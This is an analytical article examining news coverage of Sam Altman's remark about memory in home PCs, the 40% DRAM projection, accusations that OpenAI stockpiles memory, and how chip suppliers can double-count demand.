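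| Hip-Hop Wired (Smalls), 31 October | "Terrible" for gaming PCs to have RAM | No | Data centres are "jacking up" the price of electronics | No | The podcast, misnamed |
| TechRadar, 2 November | Altman won't steal your RAM, but the shortage may get worse | Not in the opening | Altman "had a hand in creating" the crisis | Not in the opening | None in the opening |
| OSnews (Holwerda), 2 November | Altman wants to take your RAM | No | Not mentioned | No | Tom's Hardware |

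Sozinov's article is the most useful of these. He explained that Altman's argument was about local inference and left out gaming, everyday programs and multitasking. He noted OpenAI's commercial interest in the argument, but added in Altman's favour that companies would still need data centres to train large models.

Popculturenews gave the same context about local inference. It also cited TrendForce's price forecast for the fourth quarter and a Reuters report that suppliers' average DRAM stocks had fallen from 13–17 weeks in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks in October 2025.

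Most of that fall must have come before Altman signed the letters of intent at the start of that month. Yet the same popculturenews article includes an X post saying that readers can't afford memory "because Sam Altman thinks" keeping it in their computers is terrible. The post has the order of events wrong, since prices had been rising for more than a year when he made the remark.

EconoTimes had the calmest headline, but it was misleading in a different way because it made the remark sound like advice to cloud companies. The article began by saying that Altman had "urged cloud operators" to use their memory more intensively. In the quoted passage, he compared data centres with home computers and didn't ask cloud companies to do anything. EconoTimes was careful with its one forecast, TrendForce's view that cloud providers' capital spending could exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. It explained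 that the forecast concerned future capacity, whereas Altman was talking about making better use of memory during the present shortage.

White also included the passage on local inference, in which Altman had said that people expect not to need "all the stuff" in the data centre, but he inserted "DRAM" in brackets after "stuff". Altman more likely meant the whole installation, because someone who runs a model at home doesn't need the data centre's processors or its memory. White then wrote that Altman considered the 32 gigabytes in a reader's computer "tantamount to public greed". Altman had called the arrangement inefficient, but he didn't accuse anybody of greed in the quoted passage.

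### From "up to 40%" to "buy up 40%"

White also introduced the 40% figure, contrasting Altman's complaint with the claim that OpenAI "is allowed to buy up 40% of the global DRAM output". He linked to Shilov's October 2025 article in Tom's Hardware. The table shows how the wording changed over the year.

| Date | Publisher | Wording | What a reader would take it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI | "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" | A goal for the makers' production |
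| October 2025 | Tom's Hardware, headline | "to consume up to 40%" | The most that OpenAI might use in future |
| Soon afterwards | TrendForce's news desk, headline | "Could Hit 40%" | A possibility |
| 2026 | The Deep Dive, headline | "Locked Up 40%", with "No Obligation to Buy" | Supply that OpenAI controls but need not pay for |
| 30 October 2026 | FRVR | "allowed to buy up 40%" | OpenAI has permission to buy it, and may be doing so |

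The first Tom's Hardware headline used the phrase "up to 40%", which sets a limit, so the real share could be much lower. White wrote "buy up 40%", which drops that limit and suggests a buyer taking all the available stock. White also left out the date, so a comparison with 2025 capacity reads like a current one.

"Allowed" is also an odd word, because OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to sign a letter of intent. A letter of intent normally doesn't oblige the seller to deliver if the buyer asks, as an option contract would. So "allowed" doesn't quite fit even if it is read generously to mean that OpenAI may buy the memory but doesn't have to, though that is closer to the truth than "bought" would be.

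Some outlets did not present the 40% figure as a firm purchase. The Deep Dive at least stated in its headline that OpenAI had no obligation to buy, and by spring 2026 HotHardware reported that OpenAI wouldn't be buying 40% of the world's DRAM after all. White repeated the older claim half a year later without mentioning either point. In about as many words, he could have written that OpenAI had said it might one day want memory equal to 40% of what the world's factories could make in 2025, which would have been accurate and still awkward for Altman.

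Sozinov, Smalls, Holwerda, popculturenews and EconoTimes covered the remark without using the 40% figure, and Freedman, Nield and Collins opened their articles without it. Most of them either blamed OpenAI without giving a number or blamed AI data centres in general.

A smaller change in wording came with Altman's visit to Seoul, when TechRadar wrote in its 6 November headline that he was trying to "secure more RAM". Readers could take "more" to mean that OpenAI had already secured some, though the article reported no new deal.

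### The claim that OpenAI helped cause the shortage

Some writers blamed OpenAI much more strongly than others. Nield called it "one of the companies responsible". Collins wrote that Altman "had a hand in creating" the crisis. Corden blamed "Altman and his ilk", and the X user he quoted blamed Altman alone.

Nield's and Collins's versions fit what is known. OpenAI uses a great deal of computing power, and its letters of intent probably sped up a price rise that had already begun. Corden's phrase is closer to theirs than his tone suggests, because "his ilk" includes the other AI companies. The X user's version is wrong, because prices were already rising before the letters and the cloud companies as a group were far bigger buyers than OpenAI.

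The articles' reporting on the memory shortage was solid, but the writers inferred OpenAI's share of the blame from too little evidence. White linked to the 40% calculation, which is about possible future demand. Collins began his case with a prediction about Stargate, and Corden gave no figures on memory. None of this shows how much memory OpenAI had bought.

Like TrendForce before them, Sozinov and popculturenews attributed the shortage to demand from AI companies and data-centre operators as a group, and to memory makers' decision to serve those customers first. Their articles were less lively than the others because they left out the charge of hypocrisy, but they made no claims they couldn't support.

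The charge of hypocrisy doesn't refute Altman's argument. Even if OpenAI had caused the whole shortage, memory would still be scarce, and it would still be worth asking where a limited supply does the most good. But OpenAI's role matters to the question of who should have to economise. People who have watched memory prices rise several times over can reasonably complain when one of the companies driving demand tells them their memory would be better used elsewhere.

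### The claim that Altman wants to take consumers' memory

Nield made the mildest version of this claim, writing in his summary that Altman "would rather have RAM put into data centers". This is a fair paraphrase of Altman's preference, at least for memory that people would buy to run AI. Other writers described the preference as a plan.

Smalls went further than the other writers, stating as fact that Altman "sees the shortages as a way to ensure" that data centres and AI companies keep getting memory. His evidence was the same quotation the others used, which doesn't support the claim because Altman treated the shortage as a problem to work around. Smalls also quoted an X post that accused Altman of preparing "to take away everyone's computers", and asked, "Where's the lie?" after another that said Altman had no remorse. He got the podcast's name wrong and mistook it for a YouTuber, so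 his article is not a strong source on what Altman intended.

Corden also recalled that Altman had earlier hoped OpenAI would sell computing "on a meter", as a utility sells water or electricity. Wanting to sell metered computing gives Altman a motive to prefer data centres to home computers, but it doesn't show that he wants to stop people owning computers. Corden nevertheless wrote of Altman's "aspiration to deprive you of ownership", and Windows Central published the piece as news, with the word "sociopath" in the headline.

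Sozinov handled the same motive better by stating OpenAI's commercial interest and leaving readers to judge how much it mattered. De Boer's summary in *Sam Altman Wants Your Laptop’s RAM*, for Gadget Review, also mentions that interest, although her headline makes the stronger claim.

Holwerda's headline, that Altman "wants to take your RAM", is hard to separate from the post's joke about Altman's 5% figure, and the joke isn't evidence of what Altman wants. Holwerda filed the post under "Technofascism", and his only comment was that he was installing a 32-bit operating system on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, just because he could. Without an extension that he made a point of not using, such a system can address only 4 gigabytes, about 6% of the laptop's memory.

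Whenever data centres outbid PC makers for new chips, consumers end up with less memory, whatever Altman thinks of home computers. The writers who focused on his intentions gave this ordinary process too little attention.

### The claim that home PCs are at risk

Collins answered "no" to his headline's question about Altman breaking in to steal RAM, though the line below it told readers that their memory was safe "for now". He then exaggerated the remark, writing that Altman had claimed consumers "don't deserve DRAM" and had in mind a future that would require people to hand over "every bit of DRAM we have". Altman had said neither in the quoted passage. Collins was mocking what he called "a utilitarian's fantasy", but a reader who hadn't heard the podcast could not easily tell the mockery from the reporting.

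The more serious fear is that computers will become too expensive to own. White wrote that many people were worried about being pushed from local to cloud computing, and he ended by suggesting that the average person "may already be stripped of their technology". He supported the worry about cloud computing with the rise in memory prices and Micron's exit from the consumer business, which are both real, but he gave no evidence that people were giving up their computers.

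Smalls's example was the PlayStation 5 Pro, which he said was hard to find and cost well above its $899 asking price. He linked this to both the memory shortage and demand for the console from people who wanted to play *GTA 6*. A very popular game can make a console sell out even when memory is cheap, so this example is weak evidence of how much harm the shortage did. The general rise in console prices is better evidence.

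The remark adds no evidence for either fear. Memory prices had already soared and PC shipments had already slumped when Altman spoke, so his remark caused neither. It gave writers an occasion to report on an existing problem, and some of them wrote as though it had contributed to that problem.

### What the headlines left out

None of the headlines in the comparison mentioned running AI at home, even when the article explained it. Freedman wrote in his first paragraph that Altman was criticising local inference "and, by extension," memory in home computers, but the headline kept only the criticism of memory. A reader who saw only the headline would think Altman objected to any PC having RAM, which would be ridiculous because a PC can't work without it.

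Several headlines widened or changed the subject of the remark. Corden added the Xbox, and a shorter version of his headline put "his" in quotation marks before "RAM", a word that doesn't appear in the quoted passage. Smalls made the remark about gaming PCs, and GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5%* also applied the percentage to gaming PCs. *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'* (Moore, 2026) reports Elon Musk's mockery. Its headline presents the remark as being about people owning home PCs with RAM, and its summary takes Musk's side.

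Altman complained that people leave the memory in their PCs unused most of the time. By his reasoning, a computer that used its memory all day would be a much better use of scarce chips. Nield's headline nearly reversed this point by reporting that Altman thought it "quite terrible" that "you're using RAM in your PC".

The Engadget headline is the clearest case of irony. Hoarding means piling up more than one needs, which nobody does by owning a laptop. Moon was presumably making fun of the idea that ordinary owners, rather than AI companies, had too much memory. The X user had made the same joke two days earlier. But the Engadget headline has no quotation marks or other sign that "hoarding" was the writer's word, and its summary, though accurate, doesn't mention local AI either. De Boer's headline at Gadget Review states that Altman "says" personal computers are hoarding a scarce resource,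 but he doesn't use the word "hoard" in the passage the other outlets quoted.

The popculturenews headline was the fairest to Altman because it kept the word "allocation". Without that word, his claim about how best to use scarce chips sounds like a rule about what people should own.

None of the headlines included the 40% figure, so people who read only the headlines avoided that mistake. They were more likely to misjudge Altman's later reply to his critics, in which he said he wanted people to have plenty of memory. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says ‘I want you to have so much* presented this reply as a retreat. He was certainly retreating from the position in the headlines, but it is much less clear that he was retreating from what he had said about local inference.

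## November 2026: the accusation that OpenAI stockpiles memory, and Altman's reply

The accusation that OpenAI stockpiles memory came from the 40% figure, a projection of what the company might one day want. The Deep Dive and White had described this as memory OpenAI had "locked up" or could "buy up", and Altman's critics on X joked about hoarding.

Strictly speaking, stockpiling means buying and holding more memory than one needs. But people who use the word may also mean that OpenAI reserved memory years ahead, or that it bought memory to keep it from competitors. Only the claim that OpenAI reserved memory years ahead has much evidence.

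### Reserving memory years ahead

OpenAI did try to reserve memory years ahead, and it announced this itself in October 2025, though it signed only letters of intent.

OpenAI's orders for processors may tie up more memory than the letters do. Nvidia said in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to "substantial deployments" of its equipment through 2030. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, puts the amount at about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia's AI processors include HBM, so each one built for OpenAI reduces the memory available to other buyers, even if OpenAI never deals directly with a memory maker.

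Other companies also book early. Duprey reports that Micron's customers have committed to more than 75% of what it will ship in fiscal 2027. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, described 2027 as "basically booked out" and said customers were now booking 2028. Relying on the spot market would be an unreasonable risk for a company that expected to need huge amounts of memory.

So OpenAI reserved supply as other large buyers do, but on an unusually large scale. Smaller buyers can still fairly object, because when one customer reserves much of the supply, they have less choice and pay higher prices, even if that customer uses every chip.

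### Buying more than it can use

In September 2026 OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model had outstripped capacity, according to a Fortune report cited by TechRadar. The pause suggests that OpenAI didn't have a lot of spare memory, though it could have had unused memory and been short of the processors, electricity or buildings that servers also need.

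The cost is a better reason to doubt the charge. The DRAM industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $192.6 billion:

$192.6 billion × 0.40 = $77 billion for three months of memory

Nvidia's total revenue in its fiscal second quarter was $96.2 billion, according to Duprey's figures. The calculation is rough because 40% of the wafers does not necessarily mean 40% of the spending. But OpenAI could hardly have bought and stored close to 40% of the world's memory in 2026 without the purchases appearing in its suppliers' accounts.

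The best evidence for the charge is the 2025 report about undiced wafers, but there is no public sign that OpenAI received any.

In mid-November, Altman said OpenAI had "some limited amount of demand and data centers", and that chip makers were planning to sell it more than that. If a supplier makes more chips than OpenAI wants, the supplier is left holding them, so the remark doesn't support the accusation that OpenAI is hoarding memory, though it might sound as if it does.

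### Keeping memory from rivals

OpenAI has an obvious motive to keep memory from its rivals, because a competitor that can't get memory can't serve as many customers. Showing that OpenAI acted on that motive would require evidence such as an exclusive contract, or purchases that make sense only as a way to block a rival.

OpenAI's rivals still seem to have obtained memory. Anthropic's chief executive says the company has supply deals with both Samsung and SK hynix, and SK Group has a preliminary agreement with Nvidia, which supplies most of OpenAI's competitors.

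Altman has also asked memory makers to expand, which a buyer trying to corner the market would not want. For *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발*, a report for the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스, 박 and 임 (2026) obtained a record of the questions and answers from his meeting with Samsung executives on 31 October. In it, he says the chip supply chain needs more investment.

He also told them that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were driving large increases in demand. A supplier who believed that would have good reason to serve those two first. This looks like lobbying for priority. Because he included Anthropic, it is poor evidence of a plan to shut rivals out.

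Altman's replies to his critics in November were about home computers and demand forecasts. In the statements that news outlets quoted, he did not say how much memory OpenAI receives or how much of it is running in servers, though those figures would be better evidence of whether the company is stockpiling than any argument about motive.

### What Samsung and SK hynix knew of each other's agreements

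One story about the 2025 agreements is that neither Samsung nor SK hynix knew OpenAI was signing with the other. If so, each offered its memory without realising how much OpenAI wanted in total, and might have demanded better terms had it known.

If the two companies were ever unaware of each other's involvement, they must have learned of it by the day of the signing, 1 October 2025. The heads of both groups met Altman together that day, and OpenAI's announcement named both companies.

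A narrower version could be true. Altman signed with the two groups at separate meetings, and rivals don't normally tell each other what they are offering a customer. SK wrote as though SK hynix would build capacity for all 900,000, perhaps because nobody had told it how OpenAI planned to divide the total, or it may just have been boasting.

The announcements don't show what either company knew beforehand. This probably mattered little, because the announcements included no price. A maker that learned of the other's agreement on 1 October could still ask for a higher price in the negotiations that followed.

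### Altman's visit to Korea

Altman flew into South Korea on the evening of Friday 30 October, the day after the podcast came out. On Saturday he met about 50 Samsung executives at the company's training centre in Yongin, south of Seoul. He had lunch in Seoul with Chey and managers from SK hynix and SK Telecom, and left South Korea that afternoon.

Several outlets described the trip as an attempt to secure memory. Farooqui (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with 50 Samsung executives to discuss AI*, wrote that everyone was chasing Samsung for memory chips and that Altman was the latest to visit. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* stated the purpose as fact in its headline. That article isn't the most careful account, since it also put the meeting on 30 October and called the podcast "Chick Pink". Wang (2026), in *Sam Altman meets with Samsung,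 SK as memory crunch deepens*, mentioned tightening supply without claiming that Altman had come to buy.

Samsung described the session as a seminar, and TechRadar reported that it was part of the company's second intensive AI course for top managers that year. Its theme was how companies should respond to the next ten years of AI. The executives came from Samsung's finance and biotechnology businesses as well as electronics, and had practised with generative AI before Altman joined them. He gave some of them a $230 keypad for controlling OpenAI's coding agent. In its statement, Samsung mentioned the direction of AI technology and its uses, but no supply agreement.

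The guest list suggests, however, that the attendees were thinking about chips. Jun Young-hyun, who runs Samsung's chip division, and the head of that division's AI centre both attended. Altman brought Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, not an obvious choice for a talk on management.

According to the record that 박 and 임 published on 11 November, the executives asked Altman whether demand for AI, memory and data centres might level off in the next five to ten years. He answered that there would be ups and downs in the short term and that people had counted some demand twice.

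Altman expected enormous growth over the long term. He said that the heaviest user went through about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes) a month in early 2020 and 100 billion a month by early 2026, a million times as many. He named the chip supply chain and data-centre infrastructure as the biggest limits on AI for the next few years.

Samsung did hold a seminar, as it said, and the journalists were right that OpenAI wanted more memory. The record does not show Altman negotiating a purchase, and a seminar that included finance and biotechnology executives would have been an unusual place to do so. He was more likely to have negotiated at the lunch with SK hynix's managers, but TechRadar notes that the details of their conversation remain private. Jie quotes an industry source who said that buyers have less flexibility when memory is short, so long-term relationships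 with the two makers matter more. Maintaining those relationships could be enough to explain a short visit, even if Altman had no contract to sign.

### Elon Musk's post

On 1 November Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, joined the mockery on his social network, X. He shared a meme based on a film, in which a German officer in the Second World War appears to be hunting for people hiding sticks of DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk mocks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim* quotes his message, "The people deserve to have their RAM too!"

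Tom's Hardware and TechRadar both covered the post as news, although each had already reported the original remark. Readers who had missed the remark first learned of it through a joke about confiscation. The Tom's Hardware headline gave Altman's claim as "PCs having RAM is terrible". That wording is further from what he said than the site's headline three days earlier, and it doesn't mention local AI.

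Musk is an unlikely defender of home computers in this dispute, because xAI runs its Grok models in data centres that need the same kinds of memory as OpenAI's. In the quoted post, he did not offer to buy less memory so that more would reach the shops. TechRadar reported that xAI had cut the usage limits of a product called Grok Bot because, in Musk's words, serving it cost too much "relative to revenue". Expensive memory adds to that cost, though he didn't single it out.

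### Altman's reply on X

Altman answered his critics in posts on X on 3 and 4 November. He said they had taken him out of context and that he had long argued for more memory production. GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy* quotes him as writing, "I actually do want the world to have tons of memory". He added that people should put as much of it in their computers as they like.

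Altman had a point about context, since the headlines had left out local AI. But the context only narrows his claim, because he still thought that scarce memory would do more good in a data centre than in a home computer that seldom ran AI.

TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals* treated the posts as an attempt to walk the remark back, but the two statements are compatible. On the podcast Altman said who should have memory during a shortage, and on X he said he would like there to be enough. His posts didn't suggest what to do until then, which is when people were complaining.

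### Whether more production would answer the complaint

TechRadar's headline also called Altman's solution to the memory crisis "unconvincing". More production is the only lasting fix for a shortage, so he was broadly right to propose it. But it will help home-computer users only if the new memory reaches them, which depends on how fast data centres grow.

Suppose the world makes 100 units of memory this year, and data centres take 60 of them. Production then grows by 20% a year, the rate Micron expected for the industry in 2026, while data centre operators try to buy 40% more each year and outbid everyone else. In the fourth year new factories open, and production rises by 40% instead. Apart from Micron's 20%, these numbers are invented.

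| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory produced | 100 | 120 | 144 | 202 |
| Taken by data centres | 60 | 84 | 118 | 165 |
| Left for PCs, phones and everything else | 40 | 36 | 26 | 37 |

By the fourth year the world produces twice as much memory, but everyone outside the data centres still has less than at the start. They would have kept their 40 units in the second year only if data-centre demand had grown by no more than a third. If demand for AI is as "unlimited" as Altman has said, extra production alone won't bring cheap memory back to the shops.

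Microsoft said in late October that demand for its AI infrastructure exceeded capacity, according to TechRadar. About three-quarters of the $45.2 billion it invested that quarter went on short-lived equipment such as processors, and higher memory prices had raised the bill.

The main new factories are not due before 2028, so more supply could do little for someone who wanted to build a PC in November 2026. TechRadar warned that the AI boom could keep memory expensive until 2030, but a GamesRadar+ headline quotes the chief executive of the PC maker Acer as calling it "impossible" for the shortage to last that long.

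The memory makers are holding back because they fear another slump, not because they lack money. On the podcast, Altman predicted that each of them would make something like $100 billion of free cash flow in a year, but he then gave them a new reason to worry about a slump.

### What Altman said on 16 November

Altman returned to both subjects at a conference that the news site Semafor held in Menlo Park, California. His comments on home computers went further than those he had made on X. GamesRadar+ quotes him as saying, "I think everybody should buy a lot of RAM", and he called home tinkering "great". He said that people had misinterpreted the podcast remark but that "there is a true part of it".

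Altman said that during a shortage the optimal thing would be to share memory and "have it working 100% of the time". He then conceded, as he had not in the podcast passage, that people running AI at home was one of the other things to weigh, and that the best use of a limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision".

This was a small but real change of position. In October Altman had treated wanting AI at home as a mistaken intuition about efficiency. By mid-November he accepted that people might reasonably want it even if it was inefficient, as many of his more thoughtful critics had been arguing. By then some other critics had moved on to jokes, and one engineer had built a tool that emails Altman about the unused RAM in a person's PC.

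### How chip makers can count the same demand twice

At the same event, Altman warned that suppliers were overestimating what OpenAI would buy. 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) gives a longer version of his answer, in which he said there had long been basically one supplier of AI chips, so anyone planning production could get a fair idea of total demand by asking companies like OpenAI what they needed. Now, he said, many companies make AI chips, and each talks to the supply chain "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips", as Duprey quotes him. Altman said OpenAI could not buy every supplier's full output and did not need to.

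For example, suppose OpenAI will need processors with 100 units of memory next year but hasn't decided which supplier to buy them from. Three suppliers each make an optimistic forecast of their sales to OpenAI and ask the memory makers to plan for it.

| Who asks for memory | Units expected to end up with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| An established chip designer | 70 |
| A newer competitor | 50 |
| The partner building OpenAI's own chip | 40 |
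| Total that the memory makers hear about | 160 |
| What OpenAI needs | 100 |

Nobody in the example has lied, and any one of the forecasts could come true, but not all of them together. The memory makers see demand for 160 units, so they raise prices and perhaps start a factory. When OpenAI chooses, suppliers cancel orders for 60 units or try to sell the units elsewhere.

Two weeks earlier, Altman had described another form of double counting to Samsung's executives. It involved neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI processors and rent them out. If a neocloud orders another 30 units because it hopes to rent them to OpenAI, the apparent demand rises to 190. 박 and 임 add that the same data-centre project sometimes appears in several companies' announcements.

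The projection of 900,000 wafers a month was one total for Samsung and SK, but it is easy to double-count. Someone who found the figure in both companies' announcements and added the two would get 1.8 million wafers, or 80% of the world's capacity in 2025. Adding the projection to chip designers' forecasts can also count memory twice, though less obviously. If half of OpenAI's memory arrived inside processors from Nvidia and others, its own orders would come to 450,000 wafers a month, or 20% of 2025 capacity, and the other half would already be in those companies' plans.

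Altman's warning therefore also makes the 40% figure a less reliable measure of how much extra memory OpenAI would take. He didn't mention the 900,000 figure in the answer that 格隆汇 published, but OpenAI had helped publicize it, and memory makers had more reason than anyone to include it in their forecasts.

He also had an interest in giving this warning, because a supplier who fears a glut may accept a lower price or favour the customer it trusts most. 박 and 임 point out that he asked memory makers to invest more while telling them to be wary of short-term demand. These requests are in tension, but both can be good advice, because a factory started in 2026 will mostly serve customers in 2028 and later, and a company that has to borrow to build it must survive until then.

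### Samsung's answer

Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy at Samsung's chip division, told investors in Singapore on 18 November that neoclouds made up only about 8% of the market, so their debts did not seriously threaten AI's growth. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 김용관 "AI 투자는 실수요 기반…네오클라우드 우려 제한적*, reports that he also called the current investment a structural change based on real demand. He said makers now had long-term contracts with their customers, whereas in earlier booms they had built for expected demand.

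Amprazis (2026), in *Sam Altman*, an article for a Greek technology site, presented this as Samsung's reply to Altman. The timing fits, but 박's report of the speech doesn't mention Altman. Investors were already worried about neoclouds because two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, planned to invest a combined $64 billion to $66 billion in 2026, partly with borrowed money.

This reply covers only part of Altman's warning. The 8% figure means the damage would be limited if neoclouds failed, but at Semafor he was talking about chip designers, whose orders are far larger. Long-term contracts protect Samsung if they oblige the customer to pay, but they don't prove that the demand is real. In the example above, all three suppliers could sign binding contracts for their memory and OpenAI would still need only 100 units. The suppliers would bear the loss instead of Samsung, at least until they came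 back to renegotiate.

Investors were not reassured for long, if at all. Lee (2026) reports in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* that by 20 November Samsung's shares had fallen about 33% in three months and SK hynix's about 34%. Jim Handy, who runs the chip research firm Objective Analysis, told Lee that memory prices could eventually return to their 2024 levels if the big cloud companies cut their spending on AI.

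Contract prices had risen fivefold, so even a return to their summer 2025 level would be a fall of about 80%. People who had put off buying a PC would welcome that, but a company that had stockpiled memory at 2026 prices would lose most of what it had paid.
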